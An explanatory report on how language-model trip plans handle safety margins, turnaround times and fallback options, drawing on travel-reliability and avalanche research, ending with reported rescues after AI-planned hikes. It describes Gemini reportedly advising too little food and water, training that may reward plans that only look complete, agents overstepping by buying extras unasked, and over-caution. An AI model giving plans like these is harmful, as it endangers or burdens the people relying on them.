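# Do language models build safety margins and fallback options into the plans they make for people?

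## What safety margins and contingency plans are, and how large they should be

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to answer requests in writing. People use them to plan hikes, journeys, training and errands, and software agents built on these models carry out some of these plans. Any such plan relies on estimates, such as how long a walk takes, how much water someone needs for a day, or when a bus arrives. Safety margins and fallback options protect the person when an estimate is wrong.

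Suppose a person asks for a train home after a meeting that is scheduled to end at 15:00, a twenty-five-minute walk from the station. One plan names the 15:25 train, which the person will catch only if the meeting ends exactly on time and the walk takes no longer than usual. Another plan names the 15:45 and adds that if the meeting is still running at 15:20, the person should stay to the end and take the next train, at 16:15. The second plan allows for twenty minutes of delay, but if nothing runs late, the person waits twenty minutes on the platform.

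A *safety margin* is the time, supplies or ability that a plan provides beyond what the person is expected to need. A *buffer* is a safety margin in time. The 15:45 plan has a twenty-minute buffer, and the 15:25 plan has none. A *reserve* is a safety margin in something the person uses up on the way, such as food, water, fuel, battery charge or money. If the train ticket is on a phone, the charge the person expects to have left at the end of the trip is a reserve.

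A *fallback option* is another course of action that is still open if the first one fails, here the 16:15 train. A *trigger* is an observable condition, fixed in advance, at which the person switches to the fallback option. Here the trigger is the meeting still running at 15:20. A hiker's turnaround time, when they head back wherever they are, is also a trigger. A *contingency plan* is a fallback option together with its trigger.

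A plan can have a buffer without a fallback option. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015), a survey of journey-planning algorithms, describes methods that rate the reliability of a change of trains by its buffer alone. They rate a change with a long buffer as reliable even if a traveller who misses the connection has no other way to continue.

### Sizing a buffer

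Time spent waiting has a cost, so the best buffer is not the largest one. Suppose each minute late costs c_late and each minute early costs c_early, and let p be the chance that the traveller arrives on time. Leaving one minute earlier adds a minute of waiting on the occasions when the traveller would have been on time anyway, at an expected cost of p × c_early. It also removes a minute of lateness on all other occasions, which saves (1 − p) × c_late on average. Leaving earlier is worthwhile until the two amounts are equal, and that happens when

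p = c_late / (c_late + c_early)

The traveller should therefore allow just enough time to have probability p of not being late. *The value of reliability* (Fosgerau and Karlström, 2010) derives this rule for trips of uncertain length and shows that the best allowance is the mean travel time plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how much travel times vary. The multiple depends only on the cost ratio and the shape of the distribution. A shopkeeper ordering perishable stock faces the same problem, and *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on that version.

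Suppose a journey takes 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and travel times follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If a minute late is nine times as bad as a minute early, p is 0.9 and the buffer should be 1.28 standard deviations, or about 13 minutes, so the traveller should allow 73 minutes. If a minute late is 99 times as bad, the buffer should be 2.33 standard deviations, or about 23 minutes, so making lateness eleven times worse adds only ten minutes to the buffer.

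| Cost of a late minute against an early one | Chance of being on time | Buffer, one leg | Buffer, two legs with independent delays | Buffer, two legs with delays that move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 min | 0 min | 0 min |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 8 min | 12 min | 17 min |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 13 min | 18 min | 26 min |
| 19 to 1 | 95% | 16 min | 23 min | 33 min |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 23 min | 33 min | 47 min |

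The same arithmetic gives the loss from a wrong buffer. At 9 to 1, a traveller with no buffer loses on average the equivalent of 40 minutes of waiting per trip. The best buffer cuts that to about 18 minutes. A 40-minute buffer raises it to 40 again, because the traveller is almost never late but waits 40 minutes on average. *Over-caution* is margin or warning that burdens the person more than the risk it removes, and on this journey every minute of buffer beyond the thirteenth is over-caution.

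For commuters, Fosgerau and Karlström take rough values from earlier work by the economist Kenneth Small, in which a minute late is about four times as bad as a minute early. At that ratio, a commuter should accept being late one day in five. Transport agencies often use a stricter standard, being on time for 95% of trips, which corresponds to a ratio of 19 to 1. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) defines buffer time this way, and in the example in its *Travel Time Reliability*, a driver whose trip usually takes 20 minutes should allow 8 more. *Analyzing Travel Time Reliability of a Bus Route* (Ashwini, Sumathi and Sudhira, 2023) applied the measure to a 6.9-kilometre bus route in Tumakuru, a small Indian city. The average running time was 944 seconds and the 95th percentile was 1,215, so a passenger needed to allow about 29% more than the average, though that figure comes from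 a few dozen trips in one month. No single percentage will suit every journey, because the buffer depends on how much the travel time varies, not on how long the trip is.

The rule assumes that the traveller knows the distribution of travel times, which is optimistic for an unfamiliar trail or a foreign bus network. The normal distribution also predicts too few very long journeys, as Fosgerau and Karlström found on a congested road into Copenhagen. For a traveller who should accept a 5% chance of being late, the measured times made unreliability about 39% more costly than the normal distribution implies. Scheduled services also limit the traveller to fixed departures, so someone who ought to leave at 8:47 may have to choose between a bus at 8:30 and one at 9:00.

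### Several legs, and chains of steps

Many plans have more than one uncertain part. Suppose the traveller makes two of these journeys in a row, and only the final arrival time matters. If the delays are independent, a long delay on the first leg is often followed by an ordinary one on the second. The standard deviation of the total is then about 14 minutes, and at 9 to 1 the traveller needs a buffer of about 18 minutes. If the delays always move together, as they might in a snowstorm, the standard deviation is 20 minutes and the buffer has to be about 26 minutes, twice the buffer for one leg.

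Fixed appointments make a plan more fragile. A day's plan might include a bus, a ferry, a timed museum ticket, a second ferry and a dinner booking. If each has a 95% chance of going on time and the delays are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Something goes wrong on nearly one such day in four, even though each step looks safe on its own. With ten steps, the chance that everything goes on time falls to about 60%.

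Restoring the whole day to 95% requires each step to be about 99% reliable. If each step has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the traveller needs a 23-minute buffer before each appointment, or nearly two hours in total. Without the fixed appointments, the traveller could start each step as soon as the last one ended and would need only a single buffer of about 37 minutes for the final arrival. So a planner can often make a day safer by removing a booking, which requires less spare time than adding a buffer around it.

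### Why a cheap fallback option reduces the buffer

A fallback option makes being late less harmful. If being late becomes 9 times as bad as being early, instead of 99 times, the best buffer for the 60-minute journey falls from 23 minutes to 13. The traveller saves those ten minutes on every trip, including trips that don't need the fallback.

The per-minute rule does not quite fit a missed train. Fosgerau and Karlström leave out any lump-sum penalty for lateness, but a passenger who reaches the platform one minute late has missed the train just as much as one who is ten minutes late. The traveller should still add to the buffer until one more minute would add more expected waiting than the reduced risk of missing the train is worth. Suppose the standard deviation is still 10 minutes and another train follows soon, so that missing the first is as bad as 60 minutes of waiting. The best buffer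 is then about 14 minutes, and the traveller will miss the train about one time in twelve. If it is the last train of the day and missing it is as bad as 600 minutes of waiting, the best buffer is about 25 minutes.

The economist George Stigler used to argue that people who never miss a plane spend too much time in airports. An article in the NZ Herald notes that Stigler belonged to the Chicago School of Economics, and that Chicago then had the world's busiest airport, where another flight to New York or Los Angeles would leave within minutes. His advice suits travellers who can easily take a later flight, but it misleads anyone booked on the only flight of the day. However, *The value of service reliability* (2013) uses a mathematical model of public transport users to show that the best head start shrinks as a service becomes more reliable, but does not always shrink as it becomes more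 frequent.

Software can work out contingency plans of this kind from a timetable. *Connection Scan Algorithm* (2017) presents a method that finds a backup for every change of trains, and a backup for the backup where needed. In its example, a traveller from Karlsruhe to Berlin changes at Mannheim to a direct train. If they miss it, they take a later train and change again at Hannover. If that change fails too, a further train runs straight to Berlin.

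The method chooses between routes by expected arrival time, which is the average of the possible arrival times weighted by how likely each one is. Say a fast route arrives at 14:00, but one time in five the traveller misses the connection and arrives at 18:00. Its expected arrival time is 14:48. A slower route arrives at 14:30, but one time in five the connection fails and the traveller arrives at 15:00. Its expected arrival time is 14:36, so the slower route is better on average, although a search for the earliest scheduled arrival would return the fast one.

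The calculation assumes that delays are small and independent of one another. This limits its use, because a fallback option helps little if the same event ruins both plans, as when a blocked track stops both the 15:45 and the 16:15. For large disruptions, *Connection Scan Algorithm* recommends replanning with live information, partly because no traveller could understand a plan that covered every outcome.

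Insisting on complete safety can rule out good plans. A planner who accepted only connections that can never fail would leave out the direct train from Mannheim to Berlin, although the traveller usually catches it and has a reasonable backup. Bast and colleagues report that research found it too conservative in practice to require that a journey work under every delay scenario.

### Advisory and agentic planning

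In *advisory planning*, a model writes a plan and a person carries it out. In *agentic planning*, the model also carries out the plan, through tools such as a booking system or in a simulated world. Agentic requests are becoming more common. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, gives rebooking a disrupted train connection as one example of what people now ask for.

Plans that a person follows and plans that an agent carries out need margins for different reasons. A walker following a written plan may have no phone signal when the weather worsens, so the plan has to include a fallback option and the conditions for using it. The walker can also read the plan beforehand and add an hour. An agent that is still running when a train is cancelled can look for another one, so it has less need for a detailed contingency plan. But it may already have bought a non-refundable ticket.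 For an agent, leaving a margin often means keeping choices open, such as by booking a flexible fare or waiting to cancel the old reservation until the new one is confirmed.

Margins also cost money, and an agent that adds them spends the user's money. If it buys a flexible ticket without being asked, the user has paid for protection that they could have declined had the agent only suggested it.

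### What planning for the stated goal alone would look like

An *unstated requirement* is something a person expects of a plan but did not ask for. For example, people who ask for a train home rarely add that they don't want to be stranded overnight. A planner that considers only the stated goal meets every condition in the request but ignores what happens if an estimate is wrong. The simplest such planner uses the average duration of each step and schedules the next step immediately afterwards. With the bell curve above, a traveller who follows such a plan is late half the time.

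A single plan is weak evidence of whether a model builds in safety margins. A missing buffer may be sensible if trains run every five minutes, and a generous one may just result from when the trains run. Comparing plans for requests that differ only in the stakes is more informative. If a model recommends leaving at the same time whether the train is the last of the day or one of many, its plan does not depend on the consequences of missing it. Advice to "allow extra time" is not a buffer if the schedule has no room for it.

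There are good reasons to expect language models to plan only for the stated goal. Anyone grading a plan can check from the text whether it includes the museum and stays within budget, but a missing margin shows only when something goes wrong. Training that rewards plans for looking complete could therefore favour full schedules. Models have also missed unstated requirements in tests. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 simulated tasks in which the request looked simple but a correct solution had to respect constraints the user had not mentioned, including privacy limits and catastrophic risks. The best model passed 48.3% of them. The models could have discovered the constraints by exploring their surroundings, so missing information doesn't fully explain the failures. The tasks cover much more than spare time and supplies, so the result is only indirect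 evidence about margins.

There are also reasons to expect models to leave ample margins. Their training text includes advice from guidebooks, safety leaflets and forum posts to carry extra water and reach the airport early. Developers also want models to consider what users leave out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, says a model should consider the intent behind a request and the user's plausible implicit goals. It also says that an agent unsure of what the user wants should err towards caution and limit irreversible harm. A model trained this way might even leave too much margin, because it can add a warning in one sentence, while the person has to spend time, effort or money following it.

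The same document forbids a model to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. A flexible ticket could count as serving an implicit goal or as overstepping, depending on the price and the person. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour, and acknowledges that training cannot cover every situation and sometimes teaches unintended habits.

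## What outdoor-risk research says a sound plan contains

Hikers and ski tourers have less information than rail passengers when they choose their safety margins. They have no timetable, conditions change during the day, and a party in trouble may wait hours for help. Mountaineers have therefore developed rules for estimating walking times, deciding when to turn back and matching a route to the day's danger. Researchers have since checked some of these rules against records of real trips. Together, the rules and the research provide criteria for judging any plan, including one written by a language model.

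### Estimating the time

In 1892 the Scottish mountaineer William Naismith proposed allowing one hour for every three miles on the map, plus one hour for every 2,000 feet of ascent. In metric units, that is roughly 5 km/h plus ten minutes for every 100 metres climbed. Walkers still use Naismith's rule because they can work it out by hand from a paper map.

Wood, Mackaness and colleagues (2023), in *Improved prediction of hiking speeds using a data driven approach*, compared Naismith's rule with 7,636 GPS tracks from England and Wales, which covered almost 88,000 kilometres. For whole routes, the rule and the newer formulas they tested were all off by 13.5% to 15.5% on average, or 40 to 47 minutes on a five-hour walk. Naismith's rule is this accurate partly because it allows too much time for climbing and too little for steep descents, which it treats like level ground, and these errors offset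 each other.

The mountaineer Eric Langmuir tried to correct the descent. He added ten minutes for every 300 metres of descent on slopes steeper than 12 degrees, and subtracted ten minutes on slopes of 5 to 12 degrees. As Wood and colleagues point out in the preprint of their paper, a walker who obeyed this formula would reach 12 km/h on a gentle descent and then slow abruptly to 3 km/h where the ground became slightly steeper. Their own formula avoids the jump:

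v = exp(a + bφ + cθ + dθ²)

v is the speed in km/h, and θ is the slope in the direction of walking, in degrees, with uphill positive. φ is the steepness of the hillside itself, which slows people even when they walk across the hill and gain no height. For paths and tracks, a is 1.580, b is −0.00389, c is −0.00965 and d is −0.00248. On level ground the formula gives 4.85 km/h, almost exactly Naismith's three miles an hour. Away from paths, vegetation more than 10 centimetres high reduces the speed by more than 0.5 km/h.

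The researchers removed breaks of more than 30 seconds from the tracks, so these figures cover only the time people spend moving. A plan also needs time for lunch, photographs and looking at the map.

Walkers also differ widely in pace. Campbell, Dennison and Thompson (2022), in *Predicting the variability in pedestrian travel rates and times*, used nearly 2,000 recorded hikes in Utah and California to predict a range of times instead of a single figure. On one simulated route, the typical hiker would need 93 minutes and 95% of hikers would take between 66 and 141. The slow end is about 50% above the typical time, while the fast end is only about 30% below it. These times exclude stops, and people who record their hikes may be fitter than average. Someone who knows their own pace can plan with a narrower range, but a planner that knows nothing about the hiker should allow for the full range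 or ask about their pace.

### Working out a turnaround time

Suppose a party plans a nine-mile walk to a summit and back by the same path, with 4,000 feet of ascent. It starts at 10:00 and has to be off the hill by 16:30. By Naismith's rule, the way up takes 3.5 hours (1.5 for the 4.5 miles and 2 for the climb), so the party reaches the top at 13:30. The descent takes 1.5 hours, so the party must turn round by 15:00, even if it hasn't reached the summit.

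The party has a 90-minute buffer if it reaches the top on schedule and turns straight round. Staying until 15:00 uses up the whole buffer and leaves the party relying on the descent time, which Naismith's rule tends to underestimate. For a path that climbs steadily at 9.6 degrees, the average gradient here, the formula from Wood and colleagues gives 2 hours 8 minutes for the ascent and 1 hour 46 minutes for the descent. By that formula, Naismith's rule allows more time than needed for the ascent and too little for the descent.

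The table below gives the latest time to leave the top under different assumptions. The slow party takes about 1.5 times as long as the typical one, based on times of 141 and 93 minutes on the simulated route. This ratio is only a rough guide for other routes.

| Basis of the estimate | Descent, without stops | Latest time to leave the top |
|---|---|---|
| Naismith's rule | 1 h 30 min | 15:00 |
| Formula from Wood and colleagues | 1 h 46 min | 14:44 |
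| Naismith's rule, slow party | 2 h 16 min | 14:14 |
| Formula from Wood and colleagues, slow party | 2 h 41 min | 13:49 |

None of these times leaves a buffer for a twisted ankle or a wrong turn. Under the buffer formula in the previous section, a party that would only miss dinner by running late can turn around later than one that would have to cross steep ground in the dark. Starting at 08:00 would give either party two more hours, but they would have to get up early.

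A turnaround time calculated for the summit also protects a party that turns back before reaching it. Suppose the slow party sets its turnaround at 14:14, and Naismith's rule, adjusted for its pace, gives 5 hours 18 minutes for the full ascent. At 14:14 the party has covered about four-fifths of the climb. The descent from there is shorter than from the summit, so the party can be off the hill shortly after 16:00.

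Some evidence from Mount Everest suggests that reaching the summit late is dangerous. Firth, Zheng and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality on Mount Everest, 1921-2006*, studied deaths among 14,138 mountaineers. According to a summary published by The Himalayan Database, an archive of climbing records, the median summit time on the standard routes was between 09:00 and 09:59 for climbers who survived and between 13:00 and 13:59 for those who died. This does not prove that a turnaround time would have saved anyone, because exhaustion and altitude sickness can both slow a climber and kill them. Lateness is still a useful reason to turn back, because climbers can see on a watch that they are late before they know why.

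### Matching the margin to the danger

In Europe, avalanche warning services publish bulletins that rate the danger in a region from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). The Swiss mountain guide Werner Munter devised a way to combine this rating with the features of a planned ski tour. In *Reduktionsmethode*, Munter (2001) recalls that the idea was controversial because it held that a skier could estimate the risk of a slope within minutes, by simple multiplication, without examining the snowpack.

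His *reduction method* divides the danger by the precautions the party takes. An explanation for skiers, Bergfreunde's *Werner Munter avalanche reduction method*, lists four of them:

residual risk = danger potential ÷ (steepness × slope directions avoided × frequently skied slopes × group size and spacing)

The party converts the danger level in the bulletin into a danger potential, which doubles from one level to the next. Low is 2, moderate is 4 and considerable is 8. The party then divides the danger potential by a factor for each precaution it takes to get the residual risk. On a considerable day, it might keep to slopes of less than 40 degrees, avoid north-facing slopes and go with no more than four people. Each of these precautions has a factor of 2, so the residual risk is 8 ÷ (2 × 2 × 2) = 1, the highest value the method accepts.

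If the party decides to ski a north-facing slope after all, the residual risk rises to 2. The party then has to take another precaution, such as choosing gentler ground, or pick another tour. On a moderate day the danger potential is only 4, and two of the three precautions are enough. The necessary margin therefore varies with the danger, and a party that applied the strictest limits every day would give up many tours whose risk was already acceptable.

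The factors are less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. According to SLF's *Avalanche risk recalculated*, an article from the Swiss avalanche research institute, the developers of reduction methods relied mainly on accident data. A type of slope can be common in accident reports because many people ski it. A later study from the institute also counted tours that ended without an accident, and Hartl (2022), in *New perspectives on the reduction method and co*, reports that its results differ in some respects from Munter's factors. The factors also depend on location. In the Southern Hemisphere, for example, south-facing slopes carry the greater risk, according to PisteHors' *Avalanche Risk Reduction Methods*. The same page mentions Munter's belief that his method could halve the number of avalanche deaths, but this is not a measured result.

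Munter also spread the decision over the day. Gruber describes three rounds of checks, made at home, at the start of the tour and at each critical slope. Each time, the party considers the snow and weather, the terrain and the people. At home it has the regional bulletin, a map and a list of who is coming. At the start it can see whether the weather matches the forecast and whether everyone is well. At the slope it decides whether to cross. PowderGuide, a website for off-piste skiers, compares the rounds to three safety nets, each finer than the one above.

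A written plan can support this process without predicting everything. It can list the places where the party should decide again whether to continue, what to look for there and where to go if it decides not to. Training material from Ortovox, a maker of avalanche safety equipment, similarly divides tours into those a party can do, those it can try with a plan B ready for the critical places, and those it should replace with a different tour.

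### Why people give up their margins

A safety margin helps only if the group keeps to it. *A scoping review of human factors in avalanche decision-making* (Hetland, Hetland and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that in about 90% of fatal avalanche accidents, the victim or someone in the victim's group set off the avalanche. Much of the research is therefore about why people go onto dangerous slopes they could have avoided.

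The avalanche researcher Ian McCammon described six *heuristic traps* in 2002. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually works, but it becomes a trap when people rely on it instead of evidence about the snow. Skiers may trust a slope because they know it (familiarity), or take risks to win the approval of others (acceptance). They may stick to a plan because they have committed to it (consistency), or follow a leader who seems more expert than they are (expert halo). Competition for untracked snow can hurry them (scarcity), and the presence of other people can make them bolder (social facilitation).

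These shortcuts could all weaken a group's commitment to its turnaround time. A group that has told its friends about the summit, sees other people still climbing and has a confident leader may walk on past 15:00 even though the risk is no lower. This is a reason to choose the time at home.

However, accident reports alone cannot show that the traps cause accidents, because they don't show how common the traps are among all parties. Suppose 60% of the parties in accidents were on familiar ground. If 30% of all parties were on familiar ground, familiarity would look dangerous, but if 80% were, it would look protective. The traps are also common on trips that end well. For *The German Alpine Club (DAV) Ski Touring Study*, Schwiersch, Brugger and colleagues interviewed 112 ski-touring groups in the Austrian Alps. Of these, 37% already knew their tour, and following existing tracks was one of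 the main ways groups decided whether to ski a slope.

By 2020 some avalanche researchers, including two who went on to write the 2025 review, were calling for a rethink of how avalanche courses use the traps. The review shows how little firm evidence the field has. Hetland and colleagues found 70 peer-reviewed papers on human decisions in avalanche terrain, published up to the end of 2022. Fifty of them recruited whoever was easy to reach, often through avalanche organisations or social media, and only three used random sampling. People who answer such surveys probably care more about avalanche safety than those who don't. Most of the studies also observed people only once, so they can show that two things are correlated but not which one causes the other. For example, people who take avalanche courses may also be keener to go into avalanche terrain, which makes it hard to tell from accident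 figures whether courses help.

Experience can also mislead people about whether a plan was safe. Hetland and colleagues describe avalanche terrain as a "wicked learning environment", where feedback is sparse. A party that crosses a dangerous slope without setting off an avalanche does not find out how close it came, and may take its safe return as proof of good judgement. Similarly, spare time and supplies look like waste because nobody needs them on most trips.

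### How well people do on their own

The Austrian field study measured what groups noticed and did on real tours. Before the season, mountain guides mapped every place where an avalanche could start or arrive on 27 tours at two locations. On each survey day, experts used the bulletin and local observations to decide which of these places were hazardous and how a group should pass them. Interviewers met groups in the car park, asked them to mark the hazards on a map, and questioned them again when they came back.

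The groups recognised 114 of the 218 hazardous spots (52%) on their intended tours and 84 of the 183 (46%) on the tours they made. Schwiersch and colleagues conclude that a group that overlooks a hazard while planning will, on average, not notice it on the way either. This makes the plan more important, since groups often don't correct its mistakes when they later see the slope.

The researchers rated the groups' behaviour as appropriate at 69% of the places they passed, overcautious at 12% and risky at 19%. Most of the appropriate behaviour was at harmless places, where the right course was to carry on as a group. The groups passed hazardous spots 279 times. They did exactly what the experts recommended in 54 cases, were more careful in 55 and less careful in 170. In 107 of those 170 cases, the group made the fairly mild mistake of staying together where it should have spread out.

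These figures may make ski tourers in general look better than they are. The researchers excluded from the second interview any group that had no avalanche transceiver (the radio device that helps rescuers find a buried person) or had chosen a tour the researchers considered too dangerous. The figures also depend on expert judgements of which places were hazardous, and the study covers only two areas.

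Even so, they give a more realistic standard than a perfect human planner. If a language model's plan omits half the hazards on a route, it falls well short of what a mountain guide would produce, but the person might have done no better alone. The comparison also depends on how much training the person has. In the study, 21% of respondents had no avalanche training, while 10% of groups reported guide, mountain rescue or similar-level training.

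### Eight criteria for scoring a plan

Eight criteria follow from these rules and studies, and with small changes they apply outside the mountains too. For a day trip by train, checking current conditions means checking live departures, and the turnaround time is when the traveller has to leave the museum for the station. A scorer should also consider what is at stake, since a walk in a city park does not need an emergency shelter.

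| Criterion | Signs that it is missing | Signs of excess | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic time range | One figure, with no stops or slow walkers | A range too wide to plan with, or a pace that rules out a manageable trip | Measurement |
| Buffer fitted to uncertainty and stakes | The last step ends at the deadline, or the buffer stays the same when the stakes change | Waiting that costs more than the delay it prevents | Measurement and judgement |
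| Turnaround time or other trigger | "Turn back if it gets late" | A trigger that would end the trip on an ordinary day | Custom, with some supporting data |
| Reserves | Supplies that only match expected use, or "take enough water" | A load that slows the party, or spending out of proportion to the risk | Custom |
| Reachable fallback option at each stage | No alternative, or one that the same problem would block | Alternatives for steps where failure hardly matters | Custom |
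| Check of current conditions | No check, or a check that changes nothing | Repeated checks that could not alter the decision | Measurement and custom |
| Fit to the party's ability | The same plan for any party | Beginner's limits for a party that has shown it can do more | Measurement for pace, weaker evidence for experience |
| Someone told, and a way to call for help | No return time, or reliance on a phone without signal | An alarm time that an ordinary delay would set off | Custom |

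The time range has the strongest evidence, because GPS tracks show both the typical walking time and how much it varies. A scorer can estimate the walking time from the distance and ascent, then check whether the plan adds time for stops and a slower party. The size of the buffer depends partly on the same data, but also on how bad it would be to arrive late, which a scorer has to judge from the request.

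To meet that criterion, a plan must apply the conditions to the route as well as look them up. Of 73 groups in Austria that named the day's avalanche danger level before setting off, 68 were right, but the groups as a whole still overlooked nearly half of the hazards. Fisher, Haegeli and Mair (2022), in *Travel and terrain advice statements in public avalanche bulletins*, describe an earlier survey in which participants generally understood the bulletin but about half had trouble applying it to a slope. A plan that says "Check the forecast before you go" should therefore get little credit unless it also explains which forecast would change the route, and how.

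Ability is hard to score because the word "experienced" in a request may mean little. The Austrian groups' ratings of their own competence correlated only weakly with interviewers' judgments of how well they could point out hazards (0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match). *Mountaineers on Mount Everest* reports that death rates there did not depend on experience, although people who attempt Everest are hardly typical walkers. A good planner would ask about something more specific, such as how long the person's last comparable walk took. The Avaluator, a Canadian planning aid, combines the danger rating with the difficulty of the terrain to show how much training and experience a trip requires, according to Fisher and colleagues.

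The evidence on reserves shows what people carry but not how much spare water or food they need. In the Austrian study, a third of the groups had no bivouac sack (a lightweight emergency shelter), half had no map, and 13% had neither a map nor GPS. A scorer can check that a plan includes more water and food than the party expects to use, but must rely on professional advice to judge whether the amount is sensible. The extra weight can also slow the party and use up its time buffer.

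The case for fallback options also rests mostly on professional custom, although the field study shows how often people need to change their plans. Of the 112 groups, 55 completed the tour as planned and 55 gave reasons for departing from it, mainly the quality of the snow and the avalanche risk. A scorer should check whether the party could still reach the alternative when it was needed. A lower summit is a poor fallback if the only way to it crosses the slope the party has just decided to avoid.

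Leaving a return time with someone is standard advice. Wood and colleagues explain that the time has to be realistic because a poor estimate can lead to an unnecessary rescue call or delay a necessary one. In the worked example, the party expects to be down at 15:00 if it reaches the top on schedule and turns straight round. If it asks a friend to raise the alarm at 15:00, stopping for a long lunch could result in an unnecessary rescue call. An alarm time of 18:00 would cover even a slow party that left the top at 15:00 and took 2 hours 41 minutes to descend. The party also needs a way to call for help itself, and 93% of the people in the Austrian study carried a device for that. A plan that relies on a mobile phone should specify whether the route has a signal.

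## Rescues after AI-planned trips, and what they can show

In 2025 and 2026, rescue teams in California and British Columbia helped hikers who had used a chatbot to prepare. Unlike most tests of language models, these cases involve real trips. However, the public knows about them from official statements and news reports, which describe the chatbot's advice secondhand.

### Mount Shasta, August 2026

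Mount Shasta is a 14,179-foot (4,322-metre) volcano in northern California. In late August 2026, three 20-year-old novices tried to climb it by Clear Creek, the easiest route to the top. They prepared with YouTube, the hiking app AllTrails and Google's chatbot Gemini. According to TechSpot's *Climbers asked Google Gemini how long Mount Shasta would take* (2026), Gemini estimated that the climb would take eight hours and recommended simple carbohydrates instead of fats, because fats "take too long to digest". The hikers also asked how much food and water to bring, and the county sheriff's office said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) that Gemini had advised "far less food and water than their group required".

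Fox Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* gives a detailed timeline from the U.S. Forest Service, whose rangers patrol the mountain. The party camped near the Clear Creek springs, at about 8,400 feet, and left at 03:00 on 30 August with supplies for an eight-hour climb. By 13:00 they had only reached about 11,000 feet. They debated turning back but went on. Two hours later, at 12,800 feet, they met two other groups, one of which advised them to turn round while the other encouraged them to continue. They were not feeling well, but they carried on and reached the summit at 19:00. (Peterson (2026), in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, gives the time as 19:30.)

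On the way down, the phone they were using for navigation died. About an hour after reaching the summit they called 911 for directions, but in the dark they strayed into Mud Creek Canyon, a deep glacial valley beside the route. One of them, who had put his headlamp away to save its battery, fell and injured his knee. Around midnight they stopped at about 11,000 feet, without enough food, water or warm clothing and with no emergency shelter. Rangers reached them at 09:30. Strong winds forced a helicopter crew to abandon two attempts to lift them out, so they walked down with the rangers and reached the trailhead at about 18:30. They later told rangers, "We relied too much on AI rather than our own critical thinking."

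Gemini's eight hours was optimistic for three novices in late August, though it may have been reasonable for a fit party in good conditions. The U.S. Forest Service's leaflet for novices, *So you want to climb Mt. Shasta* (2015), allows 8 to 10 hours for the ascent and 4 to 5 for the descent, for most people in good physical condition. Those times are for a different route with more than 7,000 feet of climbing, and the party had only about 5,800 feet to climb from its camp. But the leaflet also warns that deep ash and loose rock make Clear Creek miserable to climb once the snow has melted, as it usually has by late August.

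The estimate also left only one hour for delay. The hikers expected to reach the summit at 11:00, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini error leaves California climbers stranded*, and the sheriff's office advises anyone not there by noon to turn back. At the slow pace used in the previous section, about 1.5 times the typical time, the party would have needed 12 hours and reached the summit at 15:00.

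The advice on supplies looks worse than the time estimate. If Gemini suggested food and water for eight hours, the party would have run out at the summit even on schedule, with the whole descent still ahead. The only water source on the route is at the springs near their camp, according to a ranger's note from the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center (2022), so the hikers had to carry all their water. Mazamas, a climbing club, allowed more than 12 hours for its summit day on the same route, from a camp about 1,100 feet higher. This assumes that the eight hours covered only the ascent, as the sheriff's office described. The hikers may have asked about the ascent when they needed supplies for the whole day.

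The table scores the trip against the eight criteria from the previous section. Much of Gemini's advice is unknown because the news reports and official statements do not reproduce the conversation.

| Criterion | Gemini's advice, as reported | What the party did |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic time range | One figure, eight hours | Took 16 hours to reach the summit |
| Buffer fitted to uncertainty and stakes | An eight-hour climb from 03:00 left one hour before noon; unknown who chose the start time | Kept climbing after the buffer had run out |
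| Turnaround time or other trigger | Unknown | Debated turning back at 13:00, then climbed for six more hours |
| Reserves | Too little food and water | Carried too few warm clothes and no emergency shelter |
| Reachable fallback option | Unknown | Passed up at least two chances to turn back, and relied on one phone for navigation |
| Check of current conditions | Unknown | Continued although they were late and felt unwell |
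| Fit to the party's ability | Unknown, as is whether Gemini knew they were novices | Overestimated their fitness |
| Someone told, and a way to call for help | Unknown | Called 911 about an hour after reaching the summit |

The evidence against Gemini is strongest on reserves and weaker on the time estimate, because the party itself decided to continue at 13:00. By then they had been walking for ten hours, two more than the estimate for the entire ascent, and had gained less than half the height, so they could see even without a better estimate that they would be very late.

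Gemini may not have suggested a turnaround time, but the Forest Service leaflet does not give one either. The leaflet provides a range of times, an estimate for the descent and a list of emergency equipment, and it includes advice to consider retreating if clouds, rain or snow set in. In the rangers' online advice, Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, recommends turning back between noon and 13:00, which leaves daylight for the descent and for a rescue if one is necessary (Meyers (2022), in *06-08-22 General Conditions & Climbing Information*).

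### Two rescues in British Columbia

In April 2025, volunteers from Lions Bay Search and Rescue helped two hikers down the Unnecessary Mountain trail, near Vancouver. The hikers had become unsteady while descending on snow, and the volunteers brought them suitable gear. The team then urged people not to rely on ChatGPT or Google Maps for navigation in the mountains, where conditions change quickly with height (Squamish Reporter, 2025). The hikers seem not to have checked conditions higher up or brought the right equipment for them. The team's warning doesn't include the conversation with ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT left out the snow or the hikers overlooked a warning about it.

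The second rescue took place on 4 October 2026 on Crown Mountain, also near Vancouver. A helicopter crew picked up a 16-year-old from a ledge on the Widowmaker Arete, a steep ridge that climbers normally climb with ropes. North Shore Rescue, the volunteer team that saved him, initially said that Anthropic's chatbot Claude had guided him to the wrong place (Paracy, 2026, *Teenager rescued from B.C.’s ‘Widowmaker’ after getting stranded using AI instructions*).

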